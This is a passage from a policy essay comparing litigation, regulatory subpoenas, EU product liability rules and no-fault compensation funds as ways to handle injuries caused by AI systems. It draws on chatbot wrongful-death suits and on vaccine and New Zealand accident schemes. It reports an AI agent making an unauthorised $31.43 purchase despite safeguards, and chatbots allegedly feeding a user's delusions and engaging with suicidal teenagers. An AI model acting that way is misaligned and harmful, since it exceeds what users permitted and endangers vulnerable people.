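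Expert inspection would probably matter most in the triage case. The patient's experts could run her record through the old and new versions of the model and see whether the update changed her ranking. Companies normally allow this only on an isolated computer, with limits on what the experts may copy. Inspections can go wrong. In November 2024 lawyers for the *Times* told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a machine set up for inspecting training data, though they did not accuse the company of doing it on purpose. OpenAI disputed their account. Experts' findings usually become public only if a party files them or the case reaches trial.

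A protective order covers most of the evidence in such cases. Each side marks documents as confidential, and the other side may not show them to journalists, regulators or sometimes even other victims' lawyers. Documents tend to become public when a party relies on them in a motion and the judge declines to keep them secret. In October 2025 a California judge let plaintiffs display social media companies' internal documents in open court, some of them for the first time (Bloomberg Law, *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, 2025). Messages unsealed in the copyright litigation in September 2026, nearly three years after the *Times* sued, showed employees of OpenAI and Microsoft warning privately that their products could replace journalism. The head of ChatGPT had written of an "existential threat" to publishers (Katz, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers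 Faced an 'Existential Threat'*, 2026).

If the vendor withholds or destroys evidence, the judge can make the vendor pay the patient's costs. If the vendor destroyed electronic records on purpose, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records would have hurt the vendor's case, or can rule against the vendor. Such rulings are usually public.

At trial, most of the evidence comes out in open court, but most civil cases never get that far. Settling parties normally keep their terms in a private contract, and protective orders often require each side to return or destroy the other's documents. A board routinely publishes its factual record, whereas evidence from a lawsuit becomes public only if someone wins a dispute over access or the case reaches trial.

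### What hospitals and police departments learned from being sued

A defendant can also learn about its own operations from a lawsuit. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people responsible for risk, claims or quality in American health care and interviewed 35 in depth. According to UCLA's summary, over 95% of the hospitals in the study used information from lawsuits in their safety work.

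Hospitals already have to report and analyse errors, but Schwartz (2013) explained in a newspaper article about the research that lawsuits had alerted them to errors they had not known about, particularly mistakes in diagnosis or treatment whose effects appeared only later. Discovery also produced useful details about known errors, and patterns in claims pointed to troubled departments or procedures. A hospital could miss the triage patient's injury in the same way, because her ranking would have looked routine on the night and a claim might be the first sign that anything was wrong.

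The study relies on what hospital staff said about their own work, and it does not measure whether hospitals that studied their lawsuits later injured fewer patients. Hospitals employ people to pass lessons from claims to clinical staff, but an AI developer might leave a case to its lawyers and never tell its engineers what the other side's experts found.

Most police departments behaved more like that. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, Schwartz used documents and interviews to test the common assumption in legal theory that officials know enough about the suits against their officers to weigh the cost of not changing. Officials rarely knew enough, and some departments systematically ignored the information. In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits*, Schwartz (2012) then examined the few departments that did pay attention. Those departments found allegations that had not reached them through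 civilian complaints or officers' own reports, and court files that were often fuller than the internal investigations.

Those departments collected information from lawsuits at every stage, from the first claim to the closed file. They compared it with their other records and brought in independent auditors to interpret it. The research supports the claim that discovery can produce safety information that internal reporting misses. It gives much less support to the idea that having to pay is enough to make an organisation learn from a lawsuit.

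### What the chatbot suits have brought to light

The largest group of AI injury cases concerns chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the main claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability to go ahead, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

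The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with others from Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms did not appear in any of the court papers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). In late February the settlement was still pending while law firms argued over their fees (Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists the filings). In October, Character.AI announced that it was bankrupt. Garcia (2025) complained to the Senate in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages, which the company had called trade secrets. Discovery may give a family's lawyers access to evidence that the family cannot read or publish.

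In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. Fortune (2025) reported that he had mentioned suicide 213 times, that the chatbot had mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm. An investigator would want to know what those systems did after flagging a message, and why the conversation could continue.

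OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. It added that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts began before he used the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, but the family later chose to keep only part of them secret, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). So far, some of the most informative evidence has come from the family's own records, which the Raines could publish without compelled disclosure.

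The case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The trial judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, nearly a year after the Raines sued (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which it expects to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

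In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, even though related cases were already before the state courts (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The allegations have also spread beyond suicide and violence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

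Courts can also order a company to act before anyone has established the cause of a failure, which a board that can only recommend cannot do. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked for an emergency order and early discovery. Four days later a judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

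### Subpoenas from the states

State attorneys general can also compel disclosure on the public's behalf. They can usually demand documents before deciding whether to sue, and they don't need an injured client. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026). Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* reports that the request covered advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and the company's models and internal policies. A judge probably wouldn't allow such a broad request in a suit over one death.

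OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" to a multistate investigation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). But such investigations mostly take place in private. The public first heard of this one from a press report. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general for details the next day, and none had replied by the time it published.

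Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of making unfounded safety claims. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight complaints drew on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions. Powers to compel disclosure also depend on enforcement. In a separate case over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public material.

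### Europe's new product liability rules

Most European countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. A claimant there often has to identify a document fairly precisely before a court will order the other side to produce it, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the company's internal records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, eases that problem for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

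The directive expressly defines software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under a no-fault fund, she would not have to prove a defect either. Damage under the directive can include physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data.

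If the triage patient lived in the EU, she would first have to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. Hospital records showing that the model had ranked similar patients higher before the update might be enough. The court could then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with trade secrets protected. It could also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be important if the vendor would otherwise hand over several million lines of logs.

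Three situations lead the court to presume that a product was defective:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Even after disclosure, the patient's experts may be unable to explain why a neural network ranked her so low. A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove. She then need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, and the vendor can try to rebut the presumption.

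These rules should help people get compensation, but they may do less to explain failures. A vendor with embarrassing test results could refuse to disclose them, accept the presumption of a defect and pay the patient, and other hospitals would not learn what went wrong. The directive also has gaps. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence in some cases. A tool on the market before the cut-off remains under the 1985 rules unless an update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

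### Secret settlements, slow cases and unrepresentative ones

Critics of lawsuits object most strongly to the secrecy of settlements. Families settle because they need money or cannot face a trial, and they can't reasonably be expected to refuse so that the industry can learn from their case. But their lawyer may then be unable to discuss the internal company messages he or she has read. Legislators could limit this secrecy, as Florida does by refusing to enforce agreements that conceal a public hazard, with an exception for trade secrets. Such a law stops a company from paying people to stay silent about a hazard, but it does not require anyone to publish an explanation of what went wrong.

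Lawyers also choose cases by how much they may be worth. The triage patient's permanent heart damage might justify the cost of experts. A hundred other patients who waited because of the same update and recovered would be better evidence about the software, but hardly any lawyer could afford to represent them separately. Schwartz concedes that suits are a poor sample of all harms and that plaintiffs often win or lose for reasons unrelated to the merits. Suits against the police also tend to target individual officers rather than the institution. In AI cases the usual defendant is the developer, so a court may hear little about a hospital that removed a human check unless someone sues the hospital too.

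Delay is a bigger problem for software than for most products because software is replaced so quickly. The coordinated ChatGPT cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the Raines sued. A trial can still reveal how a company makes decisions, which may not change from one model to the next. But other developers would have to wait years for a technical lesson they could use within weeks.

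Each side also hires its own experts and has no duty to look for causes that help neither side. The vendor's expert will blame the hospital, the patient's expert will blame the update, and neither has much reason to ask whether the regulator's testing standard was inadequate. Defenders of litigation rightly reply that cross-examination exposes weak reasoning. It can show a jury that an expert has overlooked something, but it doesn't provide the money to test what was overlooked.

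Some disputes never reach a public courtroom because the user agreed to arbitration, a private hearing that usually involves less discovery. At the Senate hearing where Garcia testified, another mother said Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration and limit its liability to $100, although the company denied offering that sum. But a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft send ChatGPT users' competition claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

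Discovery also lets the company investigate the victim. OpenAI asked the Raine family for photographs, eulogies and attendance lists from Adam's memorial. Their lawyers called the request "intentional harassment" (*Financial Times*, quoted in Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*). A company that disputes the cause of a suicide has a legitimate reason to ask about other pressures on the person who died, and OpenAI says it seeks only relevant information. But the prospect of such questions may deter some families from suing. An accident board could also ask painful questions, but it would have no damages to pay and so no financial reason to blame the victim.

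Near misses produce no damages, so private lawyers have almost no reason to pursue them. Attorneys general can investigate before anyone is injured, but someone has to tell them about the near miss.

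## The case for paying victims without proof of fault

Most people injured by someone's carelessness never sue. David Studdert and colleagues found that 97% of patients injured by negligent care in Utah and Colorado hospitals in 1992 had not sued. Some people never learn that anyone made a mistake, as might happen to the triage patient, and many have injuries too minor to interest a lawyer.

People who do sue usually wait years. In 2006 Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 1,452 closed American malpractice claims and found an average of five years between the injury and the end of the case. Litigation costs, including the usual share for the patient's own lawyer, came to 54% of the compensation paid. Claims that involved a medical error were paid far more often than those that did not (73% against 28%), but more than a quarter of the patients with a good claim still got nothing.

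AI makes fault harder to prove. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) consider a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows a model's wrong advice. The patient may not know whether to sue the hospital or the developer. The patient's lawyers would have to find out whether the error came from bad data or from the model's internal workings, and an error from the internal workings may be impossible to explain.

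Comparing the model with a competitor's may not help an injured patient prove fault. If two models each detect 97% of cases of a dangerous cancer, they will probably miss different patients, so one model catching a case does not prove that the other was defective. As such tools improve, doctors also become harder to fault for trusting them. Holm and colleagues conclude that accurate models should harm fewer patients but leave those they do harm with less chance of compensation. Developers also have some control over the evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* points out that they can design the records on which their future liability will depend.

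A no-fault fund avoids most of these questions, and several countries have run such funds for decades.

### New Zealand: one scheme for all accidents

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public body with about 4,700 employees (McRobie, 2025, *Scheme update*), has covered accidental injuries of every kind since 1974. In exchange, injured people cannot sue for compensation, though they can still ask a court for exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct.

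A doctor or hospital normally files the claim for the patient. For a treatment injury, ACC's term for an injury caused by medical care, the patient must show that the treatment clearly caused the harm. ACC does not cover harm that the treatment unavoidably involves or that ordinarily follows from it. ACC's *Data on treatment injury claims* (2025) lists the causal link among the criteria, although Holm and colleagues describe the test as not requiring one. ACC's staff gather the evidence and decide the claim. A patient who disagrees can ask for a review and then appeal to a court.

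ACC pays for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces 80% of lost earnings, up to a maximum that rose to NZ$2,466.20 a week before tax in July 2026 (Libatique, 2026, *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*). ACC also pays lump sums for permanent impairment, but no damages for pain and suffering. Levies on earners fund compensation for treatment injuries to people in work, and general taxation funds it for everyone else.

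The triage patient would have a reasonable claim. Under New Zealand law, a failure to treat someone in time can count as a cause of a treatment injury, and so can a failure of equipment used in treatment. ACC paid NZ$92 million on claims over late treatment between the 2020/21 financial year and October 2025, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025). But the law excludes injuries that result solely from decisions about allocating resources. ACC could refuse her claim if the hospital showed that she waited only because it had too few doctors that morning.

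In the year to June 2025, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) decided 23,838 treatment injury claims and accepted 74.5% of them, up from 56.8% in 2005/06. It paid NZ$411.5 million for treatment injuries that year, including some for claims from earlier years. Complicated claims, which include treatment injuries, took an average of 39 days to decide in 2025, according to ACC's *Injury claim statistics*. Estimates of ACC's administrative costs have usually been about a tenth of its spending.

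### Sweden: what an experienced specialist would have avoided

Sweden's regional governments, which run most of its health care, set up voluntary patient insurance in 1975. Since 1997 the law has required every care provider to carry it. The largest insurer, Löf, belongs to the regions, so taxpayers pay most of the cost.

A patient can file a claim for free and without a lawyer. Löf's claims handlers, advised by doctors, mainly ask whether the injury was avoidable, and they do not have to find anyone negligent. They consider whether an experienced specialist would have carried out the treatment differently, or whether another available treatment would have prevented the injury. Löf also covers injuries from faulty medical equipment and from misdiagnoses that a specialist would have avoided.

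Compensation follows the same rules as court damages, including payment for pain and suffering, less a small deductible. A patient who disagrees with the decision can ask an independent panel for an opinion and then go to court. She can still sue the hospital for negligence, but few patients do, because they would have to prove more to obtain similar damages. Löf receives roughly 18,000 claims a year and pays about 40% of them, usually within months. Its overhead has generally been below a fifth of its spending.

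The Swedish test would suit many medical AI cases because it compares the care with what a specialist would have done. Nausea and an aching jaw are recognised signs of a heart attack in women, so if a specialist would have examined the patient at once, Löf could pay her without knowing why the update changed her ranking. The test works less well once models outperform specialists. A patient could then be harmed by an error that a properly tested model would have caught but no human would have, and she might receive no compensation unless the software counted as faulty equipment.

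### The United States: a special court for vaccine injuries

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it feared lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market and cause vaccine shortages. The programme covers 16 vaccines. Anyone with a lasting or otherwise serious injury from one of them can file a petition, generally within three years of the first symptom.

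A petitioner can establish causation in two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). An official table lists the known injuries for each vaccine and how soon each must appear. If the petitioner's injury matches an entry, the law presumes the vaccine caused it, although the government can try to prove another cause. For any other injury, the petitioner must show a medical theory connecting it to the vaccine, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

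The petitioner files a claim against the government rather than the manufacturer. Health department staff review the medical records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. One of up to eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the case. Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. The programme also pays reasonable legal fees, often even when the petition fails, and lawyers cannot take a share of the award. A tax of 75 cents on each vaccine dose pays for awards and fees.

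An injured person generally has to use the programme before suing. After the judgment, they can accept the result and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. They can also withdraw if the special master has not decided within 240 days. If they do sue, the law generally rules out damages for unavoidable side effects.

The programme decided 1,307 petitions in the 2025 financial year and found 80% of them eligible for compensation, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that administers the programme. Only about half of petitions decided since 1988 have been found eligible, partly because special masters dismissed thousands alleging that vaccines cause autism. Decisions take two to three years on average.

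| | Claims | Share paid | Time | Compensation | Running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, treatment injuries (2024/25) | 23,838 decided | 74.5% accepted | 39 days on average for complicated claims (2025) | NZ$411.5 million | About a tenth of ACC's total spending |
| Sweden, Löf (typical year) | About 18,000 filed | About 40% | Usually months | Similar to court damages | Under a fifth of spending |
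| US vaccine programme (2025 financial year) | 1,307 decided | 80% | 2 to 3 years on average | $143 million | $64 million in legal costs, plus government staff |
| US malpractice claims (2006 study) | 1,452 reviewed | 56% | 5 years on average from injury | About $485,000 per paid claim | Litigation costs equal to 54% of compensation |

The malpractice figure counts time from the injury, while the schemes' figures count from the filing of a claim, so the real gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. The difference in the number of people paid is harder to explain away. New Zealand, with just over five million people, accepted 17,768 treatment injury claims in a year. The United States has more than sixty times as many people, but its insurers and hospitals make roughly 11,000 malpractice payments a year on behalf of individual practitioners. Many New Zealand claims are for minor injuries, but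 those are the injuries for which an American patient is least likely to find a lawyer.

Wider access costs money. ACC's payments for treatment injuries have quadrupled in ten years, while the number of claims it decides has less than doubled. In 2024 the corporation as a whole reported a deficit of NZ$7.2 billion, which it blamed partly on court rulings that had widened the scheme (Otago Daily Times' *ACC announces $7.2 billion deficit*). The deficit fell to NZ$785 million the next year, according to ACC's *Financial Condition Report 2025*. In January 2026, RNZ (2026) reported, ACC published a plan to avoid a NZ$26 billion deficit, and its board's chair warned that the scheme would otherwise become unaffordable. ACC then reported better rehabilitation results and lower cost pressure in its *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report*. These deficits cover every kind of accident, so they are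 a poor guide to what a fund for AI injuries alone would cost. But they do show how an appeal court's interpretation of one definition can add to a scheme's costs for decades.

### How the arguments return

No-fault schemes remove the dispute over carelessness, but they still have to decide what caused the injury. In the American vaccine programme, disputes over causation have brought back much of the litigation Congress wanted to avoid. Legal costs rose from 9% of the programme's payments in the 2015 financial year to 31% in 2025. That year they equalled 45% of the money petitioners received, not far below the 54% in the malpractice study, although vaccine petitioners do not pay their lawyers out of their awards.

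About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Settling pays people sooner but leaves the medical question open. The programme also has too few special masters for its caseload. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, and Congress has not raised the limit of eight special masters.

The awards are also out of date. The estate of someone who dies from a covered vaccine receives $250,000, an amount Congress set in 1986, and consumer prices have roughly tripled since then. Awards for pain and suffering are capped at the same amount, so the most seriously injured people have lost the most to inflation.

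An official list of injuries can also become a political issue. The health department added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the vaccine table in 2017, issued a rule removing them in January 2021, and later rescinded that rule. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., may try to add autism. In October 2026 Kennedy, who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, launched a department-wide effort to document health problems reported after vaccination, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. A fund for AI would give ministers similar power over which injuries count.

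The least generous American scheme is the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency products. Claimants must file within a year of receiving the product. They must support a claim of serious injury with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" unless the injury meets the requirements of an official table. The programme does not pay for lawyers, and claimants cannot appeal to a court. It received 491 claims in its first decade and then more than 13,000 during the pandemic (MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024)).

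By June 2026 the CICP had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, under 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Only 90 people had received money. The programme had rejected 3,081 claims because the required medical records never arrived and 2,673 because they missed the deadline, compared with 1,682 that did not meet the standard of proof or did not involve a covered injury. Some successful claimants received very little. One person with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, got $30.93 (HRSA, 2025).

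New Zealand accepted about 40% of the COVID-19 vaccine claims it decided, 1,797 out of 4,542 (ACC (2026)). The comparison makes New Zealand look more generous than it is, because ACC also covers bruises and sprains, and only 572 of the accepted claims had led to payments above NZ$500. But about 15% of New Zealand's claims arrived nine months or more after the recorded accident date. A one-year deadline would be especially harsh for people injured by AI, since they may not learn for years that a model was involved.

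### Proposals for AI

Holm and colleagues propose a fund to compensate patients who follow a medical AI model's advice, given through a doctor, and suffer an unexpected and harmful result. The state, developers or both would pay into the fund. If a developer's poor design had caused the harm, the fund could take over the patient's legal rights and try to recover the money from that developer. An organisation with experts would then have to investigate instead of the injured person, and the developer would still face some pressure.

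Their two-part test would be harder to apply than it sounds. The triage patient's heart was already in trouble when she arrived, so the fund would have to estimate how much damage the four-hour wait had added. A fund limited to AI would also have to separate the model's mistakes from the staff's. If a nurse had made the same ranking mistake, the patient would have the same injury but no access to the fund. Holm and colleagues hope that an AI scheme would eventually lead to one for all medical injuries, which would solve that problem but be much more expensive.

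Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund for people harmed during supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes such as Utah's. There are four grounds for it:

- the state designs and supervises the trial, so it shares responsibility for the risk;
- victims may be unable to prove fault against an opaque system with several makers, especially if the trial exempts the company from some rules;
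- small companies, particularly in poorer countries, may be unable to pay for serious harm;
- a reliable way to get compensation would make the public more willing to accept such trials.

The first ground is the most persuasive, because people outside the trial did not choose to take part in the government's experiment. A sandbox also has a known list of companies and products, which makes a fund easier to run. But the American vaccine programme's legal bills suggest that it is not the non-adversarial model Tran presents it as. The proposal also leaves open whether victims could still sue and how governments and companies would split the cost.

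*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers how to handle harm from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It compares ordinary liability, immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits, and no-fault funds. A fund could pay victims quickly and give developers predictable costs. But to set its rates, it would need data on how often agents cause each kind of harm, and nobody has enough. If membership were voluntary, the safest developers might leave to avoid subsidising the rest. Companies might also spend less on safety if a common fund paid for their failures.

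Haykel suggests starting with a narrow trial, such as one covering unauthorised payments by financial agents above a minimum amount. These losses can be small. The report cites a case from February 2025, when OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. Nobody would sue over that sum, but a fund could refund thousands of similar payments at very little cost each. A bank or the developer could also do this, perhaps more cheaply than a new public body.

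In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would go further for some physical injuries. Logue sketches a federal law modelled on workers' compensation, in which employers' insurance pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. Under the proposed law, officials would award fixed benefits, and victims would lose their claims under state law. Logue argues that people cannot easily protect themselves from risky AI products. Health insurers, for instance, do not charge people more for using such products, which gives users little reason to demand safer ones.

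### What a wronged person is owed

The strongest objection to replacing lawsuits is that victims would lose a way to hold wrongdoers to account. Civil recourse theory, which the American legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky developed, holds that injury law exists to let people respond to wrongs. The state forbids private revenge, so it owes a wronged person a lawful way to confront the wrongdoer and demand redress. On this view, damages are more than a transfer of money to someone who needs it, because the victim decides whether to demand them and the wrongdoer has to answer the demand.

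Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* uses civil recourse theory to argue for a no-fault compensation fund. The argument begins with the duty that injury law enforces. A doctor owes each patient a duty of care, and each patient has a matching right. A patient may sue a doctor who breaches that duty, but if nobody breached a duty to the patient, there was no legal wrong, however badly the patient was hurt.

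Sie therefore rejects proposals to make hospitals or developers pay through the courts for every injury their AI causes, because they treat injury law as a tool for deterring companies and spreading costs, and hold people to account who may have wronged nobody. Sie accepts that rejecting them seems harsh, since it would leave many patients without compensation. The paper's solution is a no-fault programme for medical AI injuries, modelled on the vaccine programme. It would compensate patients without distorting injury law, and doctors and developers would not avoid useful tools for fear of being sued.

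The argument works well for a patient whom nobody wronged. If the vendor and the hospital properly tested and supervised the update, respectively, she has no one to hold to account, and a fund gives her money she could not otherwise get. The argument is weaker if the vendor wronged her by knowingly skipping a test, because a payment from a common fund does not make the vendor answer for it. The theory therefore counts against a fund that bars all lawsuits. The vaccine programme fits the theory better than New Zealand's scheme does, because a petitioner can reject the award and sue, though only for some kinds of claim.

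A patient who was wronged but cannot prove it may lose little by giving up her right to sue, because that right is almost useless to her. Lawsuits also often involve less confrontation than they are supposed to, since most end in a settlement, often paid by an insurer and without any admission of fault. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI, complained that she could not read her son's last messages, but a fund could also have paid her without providing them.

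New Zealand tries to meet patients' need for an answer separately from compensation. Patients can complain to an independent Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate, publish findings about substandard care and recommend an apology. A patient can therefore seek an explanation without her income depending on the result. However, the commissioner, not the patient, decides which complaints to investigate.

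### Injuries that are hard to put on a list

Physical injuries suit a fund because doctors can examine them and estimate the cost of care. The vaccine table also depends on decades of data about which injuries follow which vaccine, and how soon. Nobody has comparable data for AI. In the triage case, a fund would need the power to obtain the logs and the earlier model version from the vendor, even though it would not have to prove carelessness.

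Financial losses can be easy to measure if they appear on a bank statement, but other losses are much harder. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a teacher has a criminal conviction. The damage depends on who read the claim and whether they believed it, and the teacher may want a public correction more than money. A fixed payment for each false statement would be too much for most people and far too little for someone who lost a career.

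Lost work raises a different problem. If a screening model wrongly rejects a job applicant, the fund would have to decide whether the employer would otherwise have hired that person from hundreds of candidates. It could instead pay every wrongly rejected applicant a small amount for the lost chance, but it would still need to know which rejections were mistakes. People who lose their jobs because AI does the work well have not had an accident, so their claim is on unemployment insurance or some new form of support.

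Existing no-fault schemes limit cover for psychological harm. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) generally covers a mental injury only if it results from a physical injury, certain sexual crimes or a traumatic event at work. Someone who became delusional after months of talking to a chatbot would probably not qualify. ACC also generally refuses benefits for suicide unless a mental injury led to it.

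The chatbot death cases would therefore be a hard test of a fund's rules on causation. If a fund treated them as the vaccine programme treats injuries outside its table, Adam Raine's parents would need an accepted theory of how a chatbot can contribute to suicide, evidence that it did so in his case, and suitable timing. The timing would be the easiest to show, but OpenAI disputes the cause of his death, so the family and the fund could end up arguing over much the same evidence as in court.

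### When the defendant has no money

A right to sue is worth little against a company that cannot pay. Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, but it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

When an American company files for bankruptcy, lawsuits against it normally halt. People with injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, though the company's liability insurance may pay some claims. A buyer can often take over the assets free of old claims. A teenager harmed before the sale could therefore prove the company was at fault and still collect only a fraction of the damages, while the product that caused the harm stayed on the market under a new owner.

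Garcia and some of the other families had also sued Google, which can afford to pay. Victims of a start-up without a wealthy partner would have no other wealthy company to sue. A fund that collected levies from all developers in advance could pay these victims even after the start-up had failed.

Compulsory insurance could do much the same while still requiring proof of fault, and Britain's rules for automated vehicles already make the insurer pay the victim first. Character.AI's bankruptcy is therefore a good reason to make developers set money aside before anyone is hurt, but a weaker reason to drop the fault requirement, because the families would still have trouble collecting money from a bankrupt company even if they could all prove negligence.

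## Whether fear of liability keeps people from speaking

Supporters of no-fault investigation predict that people and companies disclose less when others can use what they say against them. But those who speak have several things to fear, and a rule that removes one may leave the others.

In the triage case, the engineer who knows about the skipped test may fear dismissal or, in rare cases, prosecution. The vendor may fear paying damages, and also embarrassment, which could lead hospitals to cancel their contracts even if nobody sues. Keeping the engineer's statement out of a damages suit would not stop the vendor from dismissing the engineer or a newspaper from printing the story.

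### Danish air traffic controllers

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported that they had let two aircraft come too close together risked a fine or a suspended licence. Sweden, with about as much civil air traffic, received far more reports. In 2000 the chair of the Danish controllers' association said on national television that her members kept quiet because they feared punishment and exposure. Parliament unanimously changed the law the following May.

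The new law made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report. In return, the authorities could not prosecute or discipline anyone who reported within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved gross negligence, sabotage or substance abuse. The law also exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests and made it an offence to reveal who had filed them.

Naviair, which employs the controllers, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. In EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of ‘Just Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), Naviair warns against comparing those totals, because controllers now had to report many kinds of event that the old rules had left out. Reports of aircraft flying too close together are a fairer measure, since controllers had always had to file them. Those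 reports rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 two years after the change.

The law introduced immunity, secrecy and a penalty for silence together, so even a threefold increase doesn't show how much of the change came from immunity. Two other episodes help to separate their effects. In 1997 a freedom-of-information ruling forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. Publicity alone seems to have caused that fall. Dutch prosecutors took three controllers to court after a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The court did not punish them, but controllers' reports still fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

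These episodes are good evidence that punishment and publicity silence people, but they provide little evidence about whether civil liability does, because none of them depended on a claim for damages.

The increase in Danish reporting lasted. Pilots' operational reports rose by more than 75% in the first two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), and the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year in early 2007. Some reports led to fixes. The authority found that private pilots' runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, were concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout. It had already begun a safety campaign, and reported incursions fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006, according to Christensen.

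### What American pilots still risk

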